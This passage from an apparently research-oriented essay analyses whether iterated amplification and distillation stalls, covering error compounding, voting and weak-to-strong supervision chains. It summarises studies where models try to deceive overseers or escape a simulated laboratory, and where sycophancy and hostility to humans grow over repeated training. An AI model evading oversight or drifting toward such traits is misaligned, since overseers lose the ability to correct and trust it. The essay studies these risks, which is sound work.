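One response is to keep the explanations that help the model reach the right move. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on poker and other games with hidden information, for which a solver program had calculated good strategies. For each situation, the model saw a rough description of the solver's strategy and wrote eight explanations. The training process kept up to two that most increased the model's chance of matching the solver's choice.

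At larger scale, the trained model came five times closer to the solver's strategy than the strongest version of expert iteration that Yang and colleagues tested. The advantage disappeared when they ranked the explanations at random, so it came from how the explanations were selected. An explanation can still lead the model to the right move for a bad reason. They also ran only three rounds and reported the best round for each method.

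A stricter approach is to write explanations only from facts a game engine can confirm. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search programs on board games and recorded the moves they considered, along with likely replies. They replayed every record under the rules of the game and discarded any that didn't match. The explanations described only the board changes and results that appeared in the replay. After training on them, a 4-billion-parameter model won 45% of its matches in held-out games, up from 15%, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

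The search programs stayed fixed, so this was only one round of distillation. The method also limits explanations to claims that a replay can check, such as that a move captures a piece or wins the game in three turns. A replay can't confirm that a move weakens the opponent's position or fits a long-term plan.

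## Whether the plateaus carry over to IDA

IDA has no answer key, so later rounds build harder answers on any mistake that nobody notices. That suggests IDA would stall at least as early as filtered self-training does. But unlike the self-training loops, IDA produces answers that no single copy would give, and a person contributes to them. The 2018 experiment can't show which argument is right, because the task it tracked most closely had only five levels.

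### Causes of a plateau that IDA shares

The ceiling in the sharpening explanation should not apply to IDA. A model might never write the correct 40-digit product of two 20-digit numbers in a thousand attempts, so a filter would have no correct answer to keep. A person can still get the product from the same model by splitting the job into short multiplications and additions. IDA has its own ceiling, because splitting a question cannot add facts that both the person and the copies lack, but that ceiling should be much higher.

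The loss of variety should also matter less, because IDA combines answers instead of choosing among them and can work with copies that all phrase things the same way. (Variety becomes important again if the designers use votes to catch mistakes.)

Whether IDA runs out of problems depends on its designers. If they reuse a fixed set of questions, the model will eventually match the amplified system on all of them, and the gains will stop as they did in ReST-EM. IDA needs a supply of harder questions, and splitting questions only produces easier ones.

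Two causes of the plateaus carry over fully to IDA. The model may fail to absorb what the amplified system can do, as in the agent loop where the students stayed 28 points behind their teacher. It may also learn wrong answers, which do more harm in IDA than in self-training because a wrong subanswer can spoil every larger answer that uses it, whereas a wrong answer to a practice problem in ReST-EM teaches one bad solution.

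The person's contribution is harder to judge. Under the information argument, their decisions are an outside signal that keeps the loop open. But in the design that Christiano and colleagues tested, a model trained to imitate the person produces the training answers. Once it predicts the person's decisions perfectly, the loop closes, as it does when a model has fully learned an answer key. The person then adds something new only when later rounds call for decisions unlike the earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that a very capable model might take over finding useful subquestions, which would further reduce the person's role.

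### Errors in a tree of questions

Suppose that every answer combines two subanswers, each of those combines two more, and so on for d levels. The top answer then depends on 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 steps: itself, the two below it, the four below those, and so on. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, independently, and any wrong step spoils the result, the top answer is right with probability

0.99^(2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1).

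At depth 6 that is 127 steps and an accuracy of 28%.

IDA never runs the whole tree, because the trained model answers the two subquestions directly. The arithmetic is the same if the model's training passes the errors on. Write a(d) for accuracy at depth d and ε for the chance that a new mistake enters at one level, either when someone combines the subanswers or when the model learns the result. Then

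a(d) = (1 − ε) · a(d − 1)².

Each new level squares the accuracy of the one before. Keeping 95% accuracy at depth 6 requires an error rate of about 0.04% per step, or one mistake in 2,500 steps. At depth 10, it requires about one mistake in 40,000 steps.

These figures are pessimistic in some ways. A person may notice that two subanswers contradict each other, and many answers are still useful despite a small mistake. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way from the decomposition that produced its training answers. If it learns a general rule from mostly correct examples, it can be more accurate than the examples, as seems to have happened in the addition loop that ran for 84 rounds.

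Accuracy also depends on the shape of the decomposition. If each answer needs only one subanswer, the steps form a chain, and accuracy at depth 6 is 93%. But the chain does only seven steps of work, compared with 127 for the tree.

Developers could instead avoid losses from repeated training by amplifying once, very deeply, and then training once. The 1% would then cover only mistakes in the steps themselves. But a training answer at depth 6 would take 127 steps instead of three, and one at depth 20 would take more than two million.

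### Reliability amplification

Christiano described the problem himself in October 2016. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of failing, and the team fails whenever one of them does, the team fails nearly 10% of the time. With ten copies, the failure rate grows about tenfold each round, so a one-in-a-billion chance becomes one in ten after eight rounds. His answer is reliability amplification, a separate step that makes the system fail less often but also makes it somewhat less capable.

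The simplest version is a majority vote among three copies, which for independent errors is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³.

A 10% error rate falls to 2.8%, and a 1% error rate falls to 0.03%, which is low enough to keep accuracy above 95% at depth 6.

Counting votes works when a question has one right answer, but many questions have several. Christiano's example is a copy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't agree on one of the good answers, no scheme can reduce the error below 1%. So he has three copies discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for the proposals they approve of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

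Using three copies only helps if good copies recognise good proposals better than chance. The probability that one of the three is bad is about 3ε. If the other two can't tell which proposal to reject, picking at random selects the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about ε.

A series of decisions is harder for the copies to make together than a single one. Three sensible copies may have three different plans, and following the first step of one plan commits the group to the copy that made it. If that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano's method therefore requires them to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on. The copies also have to be about equally capable, since a much more capable bad copy could win the argument. Arguing also leaves them less time to work on the question.

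Whether the two kinds of step add up to progress depends on their rates. Suppose a capability step gains Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a reliability step costs Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating between them comes out ahead if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if a capability step gains 10 points and triples the failure rate, and a reliability step cuts the failure rate to a ninth, developers need one reliability step for every two capability steps. For a net gain, the reliability step must lower capability by less than 20 points. Christiano thought it was plausible but far from certain that a suitable pair of procedures existed, and that without one, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

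### When the copies make the same mistake

If a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on each attempt at any question, a majority vote over three independent attempts reduces its error rate to 2.8%. If it is instead always wrong on a tenth of the questions and always right on the rest, voting leaves its error rate at 10%. In practice a model's errors will be a mixture of both kinds, and voting reduces only the kind that varies from attempt to attempt.

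If all copies share even a small fraction of their mistakes, this limits the depth that voting can reach. The last column of the table assumes a 1% error rate, with a tenth of the errors shared by all copies.

| Depth | Steps | No vote | Three votes, independent errors | Three votes, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 93% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 4 | 31 | 73% | 99% | 96% |
| 6 | 127 | 28% | 96% | 85% |
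| 8 | 511 | 0.6% | 86% | 53% |
| 10 | 2,047 | Near 0 | 54% | 8% |

More votes would fix the fourth column but not the fifth, because even with unlimited votes, the shared mistakes alone would limit accuracy to 13% at depth 10.

The copies in IDA are likely to share mistakes because they are the same network. Christiano mostly leaves this out of his analysis. He treats whether a copy fails as independent of the question, and discusses systems that fail on particular questions as a separate problem, security amplification. Yudkowsky raised related objections in 2018. He expected training to produce something that mostly fits its target but has many odd deviations, and doubted that anyone could build a large, well-behaved system out of such parts.

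Repeated training may make things worse. As the voting loops showed, a model that trains on its own majority answers gives them more and more consistently, including the wrong ones. By round five, every copy can be making a mistake that a vote could have corrected in round one.

### Voting over a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting can keep a language model reliable over a very long task when each step is simple. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini chose each move and described the resulting position for the next call. At each step, the model kept answering until one answer was three votes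 ahead of every other, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes gives an error rate per step of

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a mistake about 99 times rarer. The number of steps in a tree doubles with each level, so one extra vote in the required lead is enough to offset the added steps from more than six further levels. On this account, the lead needed for reliability grows slowly even though the tree grows very fast.

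The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They found far more such cases when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, apparently because excessive length and bad formatting are signs that the model has become confused, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

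This was amplification without distillation. The researchers wrote the decomposition, put the solution strategy in every prompt and did not train a model. Each step also had one correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long process, but it doesn't show whether a model can be trained to reproduce the result without reintroducing errors.

Lee and colleagues did train the model in their self-training loops, and errors accumulated. In the addition loop, a model's accuracy on the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the answers it had trained on. On multiplication without a filter, the model reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For five-digit by six-digit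 problems, this raised the accuracy of the training answers from an average of 31% to 93.3%. Combining this agreement check with a filter that removed answers that were too short gave near-perfect results up to nine digits by nine after 31 rounds.

Separately trained models make different mistakes, so a vote among them can catch errors. The method takes five times as much training, and it discards every question on which the models disagree. IDA can leave such questions out of the training set, but it can't skip a subquestion that a larger answer depends on. For those subquestions, a designer would have to use a less reliable answer or ask the person.

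### Chains of supervisors

Christiano's approach is one of several proposals in which each system helps to train or oversee a slightly stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an early test of such a chain with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measured how much this closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true answers and 70% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

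On chess puzzles, a large jump in model size recovered little. Using two intermediate sizes, with each model labelling the data for the next, recovered substantially more, especially for the largest models. The intermediate steps helped only slightly on standard language tasks and didn't help with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Small steps presumably helped with chess because large jumps were especially inefficient there, but not on the other two tasks.

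Each model in the chain was larger than the last and brought more knowledge from pretraining, whereas a model in IDA stays the same size and relies on decomposition to improve. The chain also had only three links. Its most useful result for IDA is that larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though their training rewarded copying. The strong models must still have copied some, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. The decline in copying with size is a reason to treat the squared accuracies above as a baseline rather than a forecast.

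In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how well a longer chain would work when the stronger system works against its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it, and they fitted Elo ratings to the results. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

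More steps make each step easier but create more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, the final system is 500 points stronger in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Their formula then gives these results.

| Oversight steps | Success at each step | Success at all steps |
|---|---|---|
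| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, so dividing the increase in ability into smaller rounds doesn't help in that case.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates that when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% at catching hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The researchers measured single steps of oversight and calculated the results for a chain of them. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. The games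 also assume an opponent that wants to win, so the figures are weak evidence about IDA with honest but fallible copies. They are more relevant if a model at some round starts to work against the person.

### Traits over repeated rounds

A model can pass on tendencies as well as mistakes. If a model is slightly too agreeable, training on its answers might make the next one more so. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, hostility to humans, superstitious optimism and a mystical style they call "bliss". They gave a model one trait by training it on a few examples, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Another model scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as growth if the score in any round from the fourth on was at least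 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

In two of the three settings, every round trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest output, and the traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When they answered questions, superstitious optimism grew in one setup with 24 starting examples but almost disappeared with 26, and none of ten repeats of a successful run reproduced the growth. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence, and one model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis.

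Preference training was the exception. Each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The answers remained fairly coherent, though their sentences got shorter. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained in one configuration, where it stopped after the second round.

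An invented example shows why restarting makes such a difference. Suppose a trait stands 10 points above the original model, and each round of preference training raises the trait in its starting model by 80% of the latest model's lead over the original. If training continues from the latest model, the trait goes from 10 to 18 and then to 32.4. If it restarts from the original, the trait goes from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4.

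These loops had no person, decomposition or verifier, and they used small datasets and two families of openly available models. They are still the most direct evidence on whether repeated training makes a model's character drift. Traits rarely grew in these loops under imitation, which is how Christiano and colleagues trained models when they tested IDA. But they suspect that many important applications would train the model to maximise a reward learned from the amplified system, which is closer to the preference setting.

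Restarting is the best-supported defence, and it suits IDA reasonably well because the training answers carry the gains from one round to the next. A fresh model can learn the gains from those answers, as in Singh and colleagues' loop. It must also relearn the easy levels, so the designers have to keep or regenerate answers for all of them. Restarting doesn't correct wrong answers in the training set, and a trait that merely persists from round to round will still be there in the last one unless someone removes it.

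### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would need tasks whose depth the researchers can set. For example, a program could invent a company's accounts and generate questions that combine two entries, four, eight and so on, up to a depth of at least 12 so that the gains stop before the tasks reach their maximum depth. The program would also generate the right answers, which only the researchers would use, for measurement. Since the program could write any number of questions, none of the loops would run out of practice material, and several thousand test questions at each depth would reveal small losses.

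The model would have to learn how to split questions from people's demonstrations on shallow questions, then find its own way of splitting deeper ones. The 2018 experiment couldn't test this because it used exact rules, which Christiano and colleagues list among the simplifications that future work should remove.

The loop should run for at least ten rounds. After each round t, the researchers would measure the accuracy of the model alone, m(t), and of the amplified system built on it, A(t), at every depth. The amplification gain, A(t) − m(t), and the distillation loss, A(t) − m(t + 1), correspond to the gap and the distillation error in the inequality of Song and colleagues. Most published curves show only the difference between the two. A plateau with both near zero means that splitting questions no longer helps, while a plateau with both large means that distillation isn't passing the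 amplified system's gains on to the model.

If A(t) falls with depth, the researchers could rerun the amplified system with correct subanswers. Any errors that remain come from splitting questions or combining subanswers badly, and those that disappear come from earlier rounds. The researchers should also count how often two copies give the same wrong answer and compare that with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

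Several comparison runs would show which repairs matter.

- A filtered self-training loop with the same tasks and computation, but no splitting, would show what decomposition adds.
- Votes among samples from one model, and among separately trained models, would show how much shared mistakes cost.
- Restarting from the original model each round, and continuing from the latest one, would show whether errors build up in the model or in its training answers.
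- A run that stops consulting people after the third round would show whether they still add anything later.

Using a small model, like the one in the addition loop, would keep the compute for this experiment manageable. The run would need to be repeated on at least one larger language model, since shared mistakes and the ability to split questions may both change with size. With three votes and the error rates in the table above, accuracy at depth 10 would be 54% if the copies' mistakes are independent and 8% if they share a tenth of them. A modest number of test questions would be enough to detect this difference.
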